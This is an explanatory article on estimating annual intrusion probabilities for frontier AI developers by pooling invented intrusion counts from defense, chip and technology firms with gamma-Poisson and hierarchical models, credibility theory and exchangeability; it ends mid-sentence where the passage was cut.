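# Hierarchical Bayesian pooling of intrusion rates across defense, semiconductor and technology firms

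## Why can a firm's own record not give its annual risk of intrusion?

Hierarchical Bayesian pooling is a statistical method for estimating how often something happens to one member of a group when that member's own history is too short to tell. It also uses the histories of the other members, and gives them more weight when the members seem more alike. Here the members are firms, and the event is a break-in by hackers working for a foreign state. The firms of most interest are frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models. These companies have short histories as targets, and few or no publicly confirmed state-backed intrusions. Defense contractors, chipmakers and large technology firms have longer records, and pooling addresses how far those records can substitute for an AI developer's own.

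### The event, and who wants its probability

The quantity to estimate is the chance that a state-backed intruder gains unauthorized access to a given firm's internal systems within a year. *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. This does not count because no state backed them. Failed attempts do not count either. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic reports that people seek jobs there under false identities, which is evidence of attempts but not of access. Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, which does not count because it picks up conversation without accessing the company's systems.

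The definition is broad in another respect, since an intruder who reads email for a week and takes nothing has still gained access. In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) uses a narrower category for AI developers, the "critical safety incident", which covers the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). An intrusion that continues into a second year counts once, in the year access began.

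Some intrusions go undetected and victims do not disclose others, so any count of intrusions is a lower bound. Counts of ordinary data breaches have a similar problem, and *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) models the breaches that have happened but that nobody has yet reported.

Security planners at the developers have the most direct use for the probability. RAND, an American research organization, sorts AI security into five levels, each matched to a class of attacker. The upper levels may require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and communication, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes what it would take to hold off a given attacker and leaves each organization to judge whether the protection is worthwhile. A planner cannot make that judgment without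 some idea of how often such an attacker gets in.

AI firms are already spending on security. Constantin, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building other staff cannot enter. But Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports assessments that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's third security level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, considers that well short of what is needed against a capable state attacker, though the remedies she names could also slow the development of models. Governments would also have to pay if they adopted a proposal such as Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which outlines a national program to reach the highest level.

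Insurers need a firm's annual risk of intrusion because they base premiums on how often losses occur and how much they cost. They rarely have enough history on a single client, so they rely on the client's type instead. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) uses data on 84,938 incidents to predict which kind of incident a company will suffer from characteristics such as its industry, and likens this to how insurers set rates. Regulators would use the annual risk to decide how much security to require by law. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs should face requirements to do a lot more.

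### From counts to an annual probability

The unit of exposure is the firm-year: one firm observed for one year. Five firms over four years make 20 firm-years, and so do twenty firms over one. The intrusion rate, written λ, is the expected number of intrusions per firm-year. The usual first model for the counts is the Poisson distribution, which fits events that arrive independently of one another and at a steady rate. Over n firm-years, the chance of exactly y intrusions is then

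P(y) = exp(−λn) × (λn)^y / y!

The probability of recording no intrusions in n firm-years is exp(−λn), where λ is the intrusion rate per firm-year. For a single firm-year this is exp(−λ), so the annual compromise probability, the chance of at least one intrusion in the year, is 1 − exp(−λ). At low rates this probability is close to the rate itself, so a rate of 0.05 gives 4.9%. The two differ more at high rates, because a firm can suffer several intrusions in one year but a probability cannot exceed one. A rate of 1 per firm-year, for example, gives 63%.

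A regulator worried about a breach at any of five developers adds their annual rates, then converts the sum to a probability. If each rate is 0.05, the chance of at least one intrusion within the year is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%.

When λ is uncertain, the correct annual probability is the average of the probabilities calculated from each plausible rate. If rates of 0.02 and 0.5 seem equally likely, that average is 20.7%. Averaging the rates before converting them to a probability would give 22.9%.

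The assumption that intrusions at different firms are independent may not hold. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) models each firm's incidents as a Poisson process whose rate may change over time. It treats incidents specific to one firm as independent of incidents elsewhere, but drops that assumption for shared risks, such as the discovery of an exploit in widely used software. Twenty firm-years from companies that run the same software hold less information than twenty unrelated firm-years. In the extreme case, if five developers were always breached in the same years, four years of records would amount to four observations rather than twenty. Dependence also matters to insurers, because spreading policies across sectors lowers their exposure only if breaches do not cluster. *Identification and Estimation of Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes* (2026) studies that clustering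 in 772 weeks of breach records.

### Twenty firm-years and no event

Suppose five AI developers have each gone four years without a known state-backed intrusion. These numbers are illustrative, not the developers' actual record. If λ is the annual rate of known intrusions per developer, the chance of seeing none is exp(−20λ). This is highest when λ is zero, so the best-fitting rate is zero.

Twenty firm-years without an intrusion are too few to show that the annual risk is zero, which is what the record implies if taken at face value. If each developer had a 4% chance of intrusion every year, there would still be a 44% chance of seeing no intrusions in that time. At 10% a year, the chance would be 12%. Geer (2015) gives an everyday example of the same reasoning, in which a member of the public tells people who are worried that if a digital catastrophe "was all that likely it would have happened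 by now."

The standard remedy is to report an upper limit, the intrusion rate at which a firm would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. For 20 firm-years, setting exp(−20λ) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/20 = 2.996/20, or about 0.15 intrusions per firm-year, which converts to an annual probability of 13.9%. Medical statisticians call the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials, n, the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. They require n to exceed 30 because they apply 3/n directly to a probability. With 20 trials, the shortcut gives 15%, while the exact answer is 13.9%, the same as the Poisson conversion.

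The 5% is a convention. Teaching notes from the University of York instead use 2.5%, the upper tail of a two-sided 95% interval, which would raise the developers' limit to 0.18 per firm-year, or about a 17% chance of intrusion a year.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an intrusion would cost a developer $1 billion, and that isolating its research network would cost $20 million a year and halve the annual probability of intrusion. Isolation pays for itself if that probability is above 4%. At zero, it wastes money. At 13.9%, it prevents about $70 million a year in expected losses, so it would be worth buying even at three times the price. The firm's record is consistent with almost any probability in that range, so a planner cannot use it to determine whether the firm is above or below 4%. Waiting for a longer record would not solve this, because the rate is unlikely to hold steady for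 long enough. The five developers would need about 73 firm-years with no recorded intrusion, or close to fifteen calendar years, to bring the upper limit down to 4%, and about sixty calendar years to bring it down to 1%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* why adopting the upper limit out of caution can backfire. Their example is a newborn screening test that had produced no false positives in about 13,000 babies when one author's daughter tested positive. The rule of three caps the false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000, which gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives a 5.3% chance, so the supposedly cautious figure understated her risk.

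A firm can make the same mistake when it sets its security budget. For example, it might have an old office network with five intrusions in twenty years and a new data center with none in two years. The upper limit is 0.53 intrusions a year for the office and 1.5 for the data center. If the firm allocated money by upper limit, the data center would get more because the firm has watched it for less time.

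A Bayesian analysis does not automatically avoid this problem. It starts with a prior, a distribution over the values that seem plausible before the data come in, and updates it with the data. Analysts who want to seem neutral often choose a "noninformative" prior, but Winkler and colleagues show that the standard choices give very different results when the count is zero. With no events in 20 trials, the upper limit that the probability has a 95% chance of falling below ranges from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on the prior. For the twenty firm-years, their formulas give an average of 4.5% a year under a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The average is 2.4% under the Jeffreys prior, an equally respectable default that puts more weight near 0 and 1. These estimates fall on either side of the planner's 4% threshold, so whether the network gets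 isolated depends on a technical choice that few executives would notice.

### Borrowing from other firms

Winkler and colleagues recommend putting existing knowledge into the prior. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients, which caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%. But radiologists already knew that the older agent harmed about 15 patients in 10,000. A prior centered on that figure, with the weight of only 28 patients, lowers the 95% point to 0.11%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the judgment that the new agent resembles the old one. An AI developer has no predecessor so close, so the analyst has to decide which other firms, if any, are similar enough to inform the prior.

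One of three broad ways to treat those firms' records is no pooling, which estimates the rate for each firm or sector from its own record alone. This preserves the differences between firms, but the estimates are too imprecise to be useful when histories are short. For one developer with four years of records and no intrusions, the upper limit is 0.75 intrusions per firm-year, which means a 53% chance of at least one intrusion in a year. Such records are common in cyber data. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) found so many zeros in its incident counts that there was little variation from which to estimate frequency.

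Adding separate upper limits also gives an overly pessimistic total. If the limit for each of five developers is 0.75 intrusions a year, the total is 3.75 a year, and at that rate the chance of four years with no intrusions at any of them would be about three in ten million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining rule-of-three limits gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

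Complete pooling gives every firm in a group the same rate. The 13.9% figure already relied on it, since adding up the 20 firm-years assumed that five developers share a single λ. Adding hundreds of defense contractors would make the estimate far more precise, but it would be too low for AI developers if they attract more attackers than contractors do or defend themselves worse.

Baseball data show both faults, because players' later results can be used to check the estimates. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, uses the first 45 at-bats of 18 players in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, an average of 0.400, while a single rate for all the players comes to about 0.27. He hit 0.346 over the rest of the season, so his own record was too high and the common rate too low. A compromise between the two can still be wrong. It would have been too low for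 Thurman Munson, who began at 0.178 and then hit 0.316, above both his own early average and the group's.

Partial pooling estimates each firm's rate as a compromise between its own record and the rates of related firms. The estimate for a firm with decades of data stays close to its own history, while the estimate for a firm with four quiet years moves most of the way toward the others. The data help determine how far each estimate moves. The Stan tutorial explains that the more the members of the group appear to differ, the less each estimate draws on the others, so the method becomes complete pooling when there are no differences and no pooling when the differences are unlimited.

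## How does partial pooling borrow from other firms' records?

Partial pooling needs a rule for how far to move each firm's estimate toward the others. For counts, the rule usually comes from a two-layer model in which each firm suffers intrusions at random around its own rate, and the rates vary from firm to firm. The records in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation. The AI developers are the five firms with four years each and no recorded intrusions.

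| Sector (invented data) | Intrusions | Firm-years | Intrusions per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | 12 | 200 | 0.060 |
| Chipmakers | 6 | 150 | 0.040 |
| Large technology firms | 5 | 250 | 0.020 |
| AI developers | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The last column gives each sector's rate with no pooling. Complete pooling would give all four sectors the same rate, 23 intrusions in 620 firm-years, or 0.037 per firm-year.

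### The gamma-Poisson model

Take the chipmakers alone. A chipmaker with intrusion rate λ, observed for t years, records y intrusions, where y follows the Poisson distribution introduced earlier:

y ~ Poisson(λt)

Partial pooling adds a statement about where λ comes from:

λ ~ Gamma(α, β)

The gamma distribution is a family of curves over the positive numbers, with mean α/β and variance α/β². If α = 2 and β = 50, chipmakers average 0.04 intrusions per firm-year, which matches the 6 in 150 above, and about nine in ten chipmakers have rates between 0.007 and 0.095.

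A firm's own record updates this curve. The probability of y intrusions is proportional to λ^y × exp(−λt), and the height of the gamma curve is proportional to λ^(α−1) × exp(−βλ). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, giving λ^(α+y−1) × exp(−(β+t)λ). This is another gamma curve, with

α′ = α + y and β′ = β + t

The firm's intrusions add to α and its years add to β, so the prior acts like an earlier record of α intrusions in β firm-years. The estimated rate is the mean of the updated curve, (α + y)/(β + t). Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, uses the same model to forecast bookings on airline routes so quiet that most days bring none. He rewrites the estimate as a weighted average:

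(α + y)/(β + t) = [t/(t + β)] × (y/t) + [β/(t + β)] × (α/β)

The firm's raw rate, y/t, gets the weight t/(t + β), and the group's average gets the rest. The weight depends on β and on how long the firm has been observed, but not on how many intrusions it suffered. β, the strength of the prior, is measured in firm-years. The documentation for *Rgbp* (2016), a software package that fits this model, treats β as a sample size, with the group's average getting more than half the weight whenever β exceeds the firm's own years of records. Here a chipmaker would need 50 years of records before its own rate counted as much as the group's average.

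Now suppose four more chipmakers turn up, none of them among the 150 firm-years in the table.

| Chipmaker's record | Weight on own record | Raw rate | Pooled rate | Annual compromise probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none | 0.040 | 3.9% |
| 0 intrusions in 2 years | 4% | 0 | 0.038 | 3.7% |
| 0 intrusions in 20 years | 29% | 0 | 0.029 | 2.8% |
| 3 intrusions in 20 years | 29% | 0.150 | 0.071 | 6.8% |

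Two years without an intrusion barely change a firm's estimated rate, while twenty lower it by more than a quarter. Pooling cuts the raw rate of the firm with three intrusions by more than half. Under this prior, fewer than one chipmaker in 200 has a true rate as high as 0.15, so bad luck is the more likely explanation for much of that firm's record.

Pooling also narrows the uncertainty. With no pooling, the upper limit for a firm with 20 clean years was 0.15 intrusions per firm-year. Under the updated gamma curve, the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.068. This improvement depends entirely on the prior, so it is only as reliable as the judgment that this firm belongs with the other chipmakers.

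The last column of the table allows for the remaining uncertainty about λ. Averaging exp(−λ), the chance of a year with no intrusions, over the updated gamma curve gives (β′/(β′ + 1))^α′, so

annual compromise probability = 1 − (β′/(β′ + 1))^α′

For the firm with three intrusions, α′ = 5 and β′ = 70, so the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 1 − (70/71)^5, or 6.8%. Using the pooled rate in 1 − exp(−λ) would give 6.9%. The gap grows with the length of the period. Over ten years, the chance is 1 − (70/80)^5, or 49%, while the exponential formula gives 51%.

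The length of the record, t, needs as much care as the count. Gudavadze warns that a day with no bookings is no evidence of weak demand if the flight never operated or the airline had closed the fare. Likewise, a year with no recorded intrusions is no evidence of a low intrusion rate if the firm could not have noticed an intruder. If a chipmaker detects and discloses only half of its intrusions, its 20 years without a recorded intrusion count as only ten years of evidence. Its pooled rate is then 2/60, or 0.033, instead of 0.029, provided the prior describes actual rather than recorded intrusions.

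### What the prior strength measures

The value of β depends on how much firms' rates differ. It equals the gamma's mean divided by its variance, (α/β)/(α/β²), so a wide spread of rates means a weak prior. In the example, rates average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.028. If chipmakers were much more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.01, β would be 400 and the firm with three intrusions would get a pooled rate of 0.045. With a standard deviation of 0.08, β would be 6.25 and the same firm's rate would be 0.124. The firm with 20 clean years would get a pooled rate of 0.038 with the smaller standard deviation and 0.010 with the larger one.

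Insurers used the same weighting for decades before statisticians gave it this interpretation. American actuaries combined a client's own claims with those of its class, using a weight they called credibility. Haines, Goold and Shoun (2025) point out in *A Bayesian workflow for securitizing casualty insurance risk* that a common form of hierarchical pooling is mathematically identical to a credibility formula Whitney published in 1918.

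Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, gave a general justification. He showed that the linear combination of a client's average and the class average with the smallest expected squared error gives the client's own record a weight of n/(n + k) after n years. The constant k is the typical year-to-year variance of one client's claims divided by the variance of the true averages across clients. For Poisson counts, the yearly variance equals the rate, so k in the chipmaker example is 0.04/0.0008 = 50, the same value as β.

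Bühlmann's derivation makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution. This is useful here because six events are too few to establish whether chipmakers' intrusion rates follow a gamma distribution. If the rates followed another distribution with the same mean and variance, the pooled rates in the table would still be the best linear estimates. The upper limits and annual probabilities do depend on the shape, though at low rates the annual probability stays close to the pooled rate.

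### How one firm's record reaches another

So far, each of the four chipmakers' records affects only its own estimate. Because α and β are fixed at 2 and 50, a new intrusion at one firm would raise that firm's estimate and leave the other three unchanged. Jewell (1975), in *The Use of Collateral Data in Credibility Theory*, noted that this feature of the classical formula disturbed many analysts. The formula gave no weight to the claims of other clients in the same portfolio, even though an insurer would in practice use those claims to calculate the portfolio's average.

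The formula is correct if we already know how rates vary among chipmakers, because intrusions at one chipmaker then teach us nothing about another. Jewell treated the portfolio's average as uncertain too. In his model, each insurer's portfolio is drawn from a larger population of portfolios and may be better or worse than the national average. Any client's claims are then evidence about the whole portfolio, so they change the estimate for every other client. If portfolios hardly differ, the national average is enough and the other clients' claims add almost nothing. The more portfolios differ, the more the model relies on the portfolio's own claims, and when the differences are enormous it gives the national average almost no weight.

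One firm's intrusion record affects the estimates for other firms because the analyst is uncertain about α and β. A break-in at one chipmaker is evidence that chipmakers in general are easier to break into than the analyst believed, so the estimates for the others should rise.

Jewell also found that longer records from the same firms cannot remove all uncertainty about the group average. If an analyst watched the same five chipmakers for a century, their five rates would be well known, but the average for chipmakers in general would remain uncertain because those five might be unusual. Only adding more chipmakers would reduce that uncertainty. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, reach the same conclusion for nuclear plants. With only about ten plants, the analyst's initial assumptions about the group keep affecting the answer no matter how long the plants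 run.

### Estimating α and β

Analysts handle unknown values of α and β in two main ways. Empirical Bayes estimates them from the group's records and then treats the estimates as exact. Full Bayes gives α and β a prior, called a hyperprior, and averages over the values that remain plausible given the records.

Herbert Robbins, the statistician who founded empirical Bayes, showed in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956) that with enough Poisson counts an analyst can estimate rates without specifying a prior. For firms observed over equal periods, his estimate for a firm with x intrusions is (x + 1) times the number of firms with x + 1 intrusions, divided by the number with x. If 95 firms record no intrusions in a year, four record one and a single firm records two, then a firm with none gets 1 × 4/95, or 0.042, which seems reasonable. A firm with one intrusion gets 2 × 1/4, or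 0.5, and the firm with two gets zero, because no firm recorded three.

Results like that explain why Jana, Polyanskiy and Wu (2022), in *Optimal empirical Bayes estimation for the Poisson model via minimum-distance methods*, write that rarely observed counts can easily derail Robbins's estimator. With intrusions, nearly every count above zero is rare. Assuming a gamma curve avoids the erratic jumps, but the data are too sparse to test that assumption.

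With a gamma curve, the analyst averages over λ to calculate how probable each firm's count is for a given α and β, then picks the α and β that make the whole set of records most probable. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, did this for 23 sources of data on nuclear plants losing outside power. Eight of the 23 had recorded no events. The best-fitting values were α = 2.1 and β = 23 years, for an average of 0.09 events a year. The source with the longest record without an event, 26 years, then gets an estimate of 0.043 a year rather than zero. The source with the most events, five in 21.5 years, gets an estimate of 0.16 a year, down from its own rate of 0.23.

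Empirical Bayes has three weaknesses here. It ignores the uncertainty in α and β, which is small with 23 sources but large with four sectors. Bunea and colleagues also object that it uses each firm's data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it. Finally, if every count in the group is zero, as for the five AI developers, the best-fitting curve puts all its weight on a rate of zero, so applying empirical Bayes to the AI developers alone would repeat the error that pooling was meant to correct.

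Full Bayes averages over the plausible values of α and β instead of choosing one pair. Suppose the other chipmakers' records leave two pairs equally plausible. The first is α = 2 and β = 50. The second, α = 0.25 and β = 6.25, has the same average rate but much more variation between chipmakers. For the firm with three intrusions in 20 years, the first pair gives an estimate of 0.071 intrusions a year and the second gives 0.124. The firm's own record slightly favors the first pair, by 57% to 43%, so the full Bayes estimate is the average with those weights, 0.094. An analyst who had used only the first pair would have reported 0.071 and overlooked a good chance that the firm is much easier to enter.

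Because α and β can take any values, software approximates the average by drawing thousands of random samples. When Kelly and Atwood ran full Bayes on the power-loss data, two runs still disagreed after more than a million draws. Two events in 50 years, four in 100 and 20 in 500 all imply the same average, so many pairs of values fit the data almost equally well. Rewriting the model in terms of the average rate and the relative spread brought the runs into agreement within a few thousand draws. The result then matched empirical Bayes almost exactly, with a mean of 0.09 and a 90% interval from 0.02 to 0.20. Kelly and Atwood caution that full Bayes intervals are usually wider than empirical Bayes intervals.

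Agreement is less likely when there are fewer events. Bunea and colleagues report that, under a gamma prior, different but defensible limits on the range of α and β can change the median and upper limit of a failure rate by up to a factor of five. Full Bayes would give a positive rate for the AI developers even if they were the only firms in the analysis, but the hyperprior would mostly determine that rate.

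Nuclear engineers adopted these methods because serious failures at any one plant are rare. Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980), in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, took general failure rates from published literature and updated them with a plant's own data. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, used Bayes' theorem twice, first to build the general distribution from failure records and then to specialize it to one machine. He made this practical by replacing continuous curves with a list of discrete values, so that he could use sums instead of integrals. Kelly and Atwood describe the procedure as closely related to modern hierarchical Bayes. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) traces the idea of going fully Bayesian back further, to Robbins's first paper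 on the subject in 1951.

New insurance programs are in a position similar to an AI developer's. A commercial car insurance program, for example, may have only five years of claims. Haines and colleagues fit a full hierarchical model to older programs in the same line of business and use a summary of the group-level results as the prior for the newcomer. When the group is small, they advise adjusting the prior's spread so that it does not imply too much certainty. Someone must decide which group the newcomer belongs to, which is easier for a car insurance program than for an AI developer.

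Combining firms' records improves estimates on average. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) credits Robbins and Charles Stein with showing that combining exchangeable problems improves decisions for the whole set. That is enough for an insurer with thousands of clients, but a security planner at one developer cares about a single firm, and pooling can make that firm's estimate worse if its true intrusion rate is far from the group's average.

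### Firms within sectors

A single gamma curve treats all firms as members of one group. The invented data have firms inside sectors, and two chipmakers presumably resemble each other more than a chipmaker resembles a defense contractor. A three-level model can represent this by working with the logarithm of the rate:

log λ = μ + sector effect + firm effect

Here μ sets the typical rate across the whole population. The sector and firm effects each follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation is τ for sectors (the between-sector spread) and σ for firms. The counts are still Poisson. The effects add on the logarithmic scale, so they multiply the rate, λ is log-normal, and no rate can be negative. With τ = 0.5, for example, about two-thirds of sectors have typical rates within a factor of 1.65 of the population's typical rate.

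Insurers use models of the same form. *Insurance pricing with hierarchically structured data* (Campo and Antonio, 2022) applies them to workplace injury insurance for companies grouped into branches within industries, such as fishing within agriculture. In the simplest version, the estimate for a branch is a weighted average of its own claims and the estimate for its industry. The industry's estimate is a weighted average of its branches' claims and the overall mean. The weights depend on how much claims vary within a branch, between branches and between industries.

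Suppose a chipmaker reports three intrusions in a year. The cause could be bad luck, a weakness at that firm, a campaign against chipmakers, or a rise in state-backed hacking everywhere. If other chipmakers had few intrusions, the model attributes most of the change to the firm effect, and estimates for other firms hardly change. If many chipmakers were hit while other sectors were not, the sector effect for chipmakers rises. The term μ, which is the only one that chipmakers share with AI developers, rises much only when the records also support a higher rate for the population.

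A rough calculation with the invented data shows the size of the effect. It sets τ at 0.5, ignores differences between firms in the same sector, and approximates the uncertainty in each established sector's log rate with a normal curve. The three established sectors then imply a typical rate of 0.038, and the median estimate for AI developers after 20 clean firm-years is about 0.030. If the chipmakers had 12 intrusions instead of 6, the typical rate would be 0.050 and the AI developers' estimate would be about 0.037, nearly a quarter higher, even though their own record is the same. A larger τ would weaken the connection, and τ is hard to estimate from so few sectors.

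Choosing a log-normal curve over a gamma makes little difference when rates are similar. On the power-loss data, Kelly and Atwood found a mean of 0.10 with the log-normal and 0.09 with the gamma. They also fitted both to failure rates for digital control equipment, which varied enormously from source to source. There the gamma gave a mean of 0.09 and the log-normal 1.1, though the medians were close, at 0.011 and 0.007. A log-normal curve has a long upper tail, and when the spread is uncertain a few extreme values dominate the mean. The log-normal mean was higher than that curve's 95th percentile of 0.55.

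Kelly and Atwood suggest reporting the median in such cases, but the median leaves out the bad outcomes that planners and insurers most need to prepare for. The annual compromise probability partly avoids the problem because it cannot exceed one, however large λ becomes. A rate of 50 intrusions a year adds 50 times as much to the average rate as a rate of 1 does, but only about 1.6 times as much to the average probability.

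## Are frontier AI developers exchangeable with defense contractors, chipmakers and large technology firms?

The formulas for partial pooling work on any list of firms. If an analyst added 200 firm-years of records from bakeries to the invented data, the estimate for AI developers would move toward the bakeries' rate, and nothing in the calculation would show that this was a mistake. The analyst leaves bakeries out because they differ from AI developers in ways that matter to hackers. Statisticians make that kind of judgment precise with the concept of exchangeability.

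### What exchangeability means

Firms are exchangeable when an analyst could swap their labels without changing any belief about their rates before seeing the counts. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives the formal condition. For intrusion rates λ₁ to λₖ at k firms, it requires

p(λ₁, λ₂, …, λₖ) = p(λ_π(1), λ_π(2), …, λ_π(k))

for every reordering π of the labels. Here p is the joint density, which describes what the analyst believes about all the rates at once.

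A chipmaker and an AI developer are exchangeable only if swapping their labels would not change an analyst's beliefs about their intrusion rates before the analyst has seen either firm's record. They are not exchangeable if the analyst expects a higher rate at one firm. They are also not exchangeable if the analyst expects a rate of 0.04 at both firms but is much less sure about the AI developer.

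Exchangeable rates need not be equal. Suppose the analyst knows that one of two chipmakers has a rate of 0.01 and the other 0.10, but not which is which. The rates differ, but the firms are exchangeable because the analyst can't tell from their names which has the higher rate, so the expected rate for each is 0.055. In *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, Gelman (2022) describes how the statistician Oscar Kempthorne missed this distinction in 1972. Kempthorne doubted that anyone could realistically treat schools as exchangeable when records showed that they differed widely. Gelman replies that a hierarchical model estimates those differences.

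The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what the judgment commits an analyst to. According to the general version of his representation theorem, if rates are exchangeable however many firms join the list, then

p(λ₁, …, λₖ) = ∫ p(λ₁ | φ) × … × p(λₖ | φ) × p(φ) dφ

The analyst must reason as if each firm's rate were an independent draw from one common distribution, whose parameters φ are unknown and have their own prior. The full Bayes model in the previous section has this structure, with α and β as the unknown parameters. Anyone who judges chipmakers exchangeable in this sense has therefore accepted a hierarchical model. Bernardo stresses that the theorem proves only that a suitable distribution and prior exist. It does not show that the distribution is gamma or specify the prior.

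The theorem's condition about further firms excludes the example of the two chipmakers, because no third chipmaker could join the pair on the same terms. Learning that one has the rate of 0.10 proves that the other's is 0.01, whereas with draws from a common distribution, a high rate at one firm tends to raise the estimate for the rest. Likewise, an analyst who pools four sectors has to believe that they represent a larger population of sectors that could have been in the data.

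The three-level model from the previous section assumes exchangeability among the years within a firm, the firms within a sector, and the sectors within the population. It therefore needs the chip and AI sectors to be exchangeable, but not an individual chipmaker and an individual AI developer. The sectors' typical rates can still differ, and τ, the between-sector spread, describes by how much. Even this weaker assumption fails if the analyst has a reason, before seeing any counts, to expect the AI sector's rate to be higher or lower than the others.

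Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, regard such judgments of similarity as more basic than probability, and ask how far data can support them and how far they rest on "pure faith". The data do little to show which sector AI developers resemble, because 20 firm-years without a known intrusion would be unsurprising at any of the three sectors' rates. In the invented data, the chance of such a record is 30% at the contractors' rate, 45% at the chipmakers' and 67% at the large technology firms'.

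### Allowing for known differences

Firms that are not exchangeable may become so once the analyst accounts for their known traits. Bernardo gives the example of a drug trial in which patients of different sexes and ethnic groups receive different doses. Statisticians would rarely treat all the patients as exchangeable, but they might do so for patients with the same dose, sex and ethnic group. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, define this as conditional exchangeability. They treat inference as moving from recorded cases to a new one, so the analyst must judge whether the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

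Choosing the traits takes care, because one cannot tell from the numbers alone which comparison to use. In one of Lindley and Novick's examples, half of the treated patients recover, compared with 40% of the untreated, but among men and among women separately, the untreated do better by ten percentage points. The reversal arises because the doctor mostly treated men, who recover more often anyway, so a new patient should refuse the treatment. Lindley and Novick then apply the same numbers to two varieties of a plant, with some plants growing tall and others short. The variety with the better overall yield does worse among tall plants and among short ones, but a farmer should still plant it, because height is partly a result of the variety.

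A firm's defenses affect how often intruders get in, which is a reason to compare an AI developer only with firms that are equally well defended. But firms also strengthen their defenses in response to intrusions, so the best-protected contractors may be the ones that attackers wanted most. If so, an analyst who matched on defenses would be comparing the developer with unusually attractive targets.

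Gelman recommends putting known differences into the model as predictors. In the three-level model this gives

log λ = μ + b × x + sector effect + firm effect

where x is a known trait, such as the logarithm of the firm's number of employees, and b is the size of its influence. Only the effects that remain after allowing for x then have to be exchangeable. In a comment under his post, Gelman adds that leaving out a predictor amounts to setting its coefficient to exactly zero, which is false in nearly any real case. Putting AI developers and contractors under a single gamma curve therefore assumes that being an AI developer makes no difference to a firm's expected rate.

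Setting x to 1 for AI developers and 0 for everyone else lets the model give developers a different rate, but the analyst has to supply b from outside the data, as a targeting multiplier. The developers have no known intrusions, so the value of b that best fits the counts again drives their rate to zero. If developers attract three times as many attacks as contractors and are otherwise similar, the analyst adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the logarithm of their rate. Developers' rates divided by three are then exchangeable with contractors' rates.

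### The reference class problem

A commenter on Gelman's post called exchangeability a choice about which information to use. If he knows only that a clinical trial comes from a certain database, he treats it as exchangeable with every other trial there, but once he learns that it is a phase 2 trial, he compares it only with other phase 2 trials. Another commenter objected that anyone who looks closely enough will always find distinguishing features.

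Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) adapt a definition from Alan Hájek (2007) and say the problem arises when an individual belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the event is more frequent in one than in the other. In one of their examples, Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, is at a rodeo where 99% of the people entered without paying, compared with 33% of the Canadians and 10% of the former Boy Scouts. Alfred is the only person in both groups, so there are no data on people like him, and the chance that he sneaked in could be any of these three figures.

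An AI developer belongs to several reference classes, each with its own intrusion rate. OpenAI, for example, is a software company, a heavy user of data centers, a young firm that grew very quickly, and a holder of technology that foreign governments want. The narrowest class, frontier AI developers, has too short a record to give a reliable rate by itself, which is why the analysis borrows data from other firms.

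Roth and Tolbert show that the problem eases when someone makes many predictions at once. If two models both match the known averages but disagree about a large number of people, those people form a new reference class. Checking what happened to them exposes an error in at least one model, which the analyst can then correct. An insurer with thousands of clients could do this, but five AI developers provide too little data. Suppose one model gives them the large technology firms' invented rate of 0.02 a year and another gives them the contractors' 0.06. Over the next five years the models would predict 0.5 and 1.5 known intrusions, and a count of zero or one would be plausible under both.

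Partial pooling does not solve the problem, because the analyst still has to choose the hierarchy. An analyst who treats AI developers as a branch of the technology industry will get a different estimate from one who groups them with chipmakers as strategic industries. Roth and Tolbert accept that a theory of how the event comes about can help to justify the choice, provided that the theory holds up against data. For intrusions, the natural theory describes the steps from an attacker's motive to the attack's appearance in the public record.

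### From an attempt to a recorded intrusion

The rate at which intrusions enter the record is a product:

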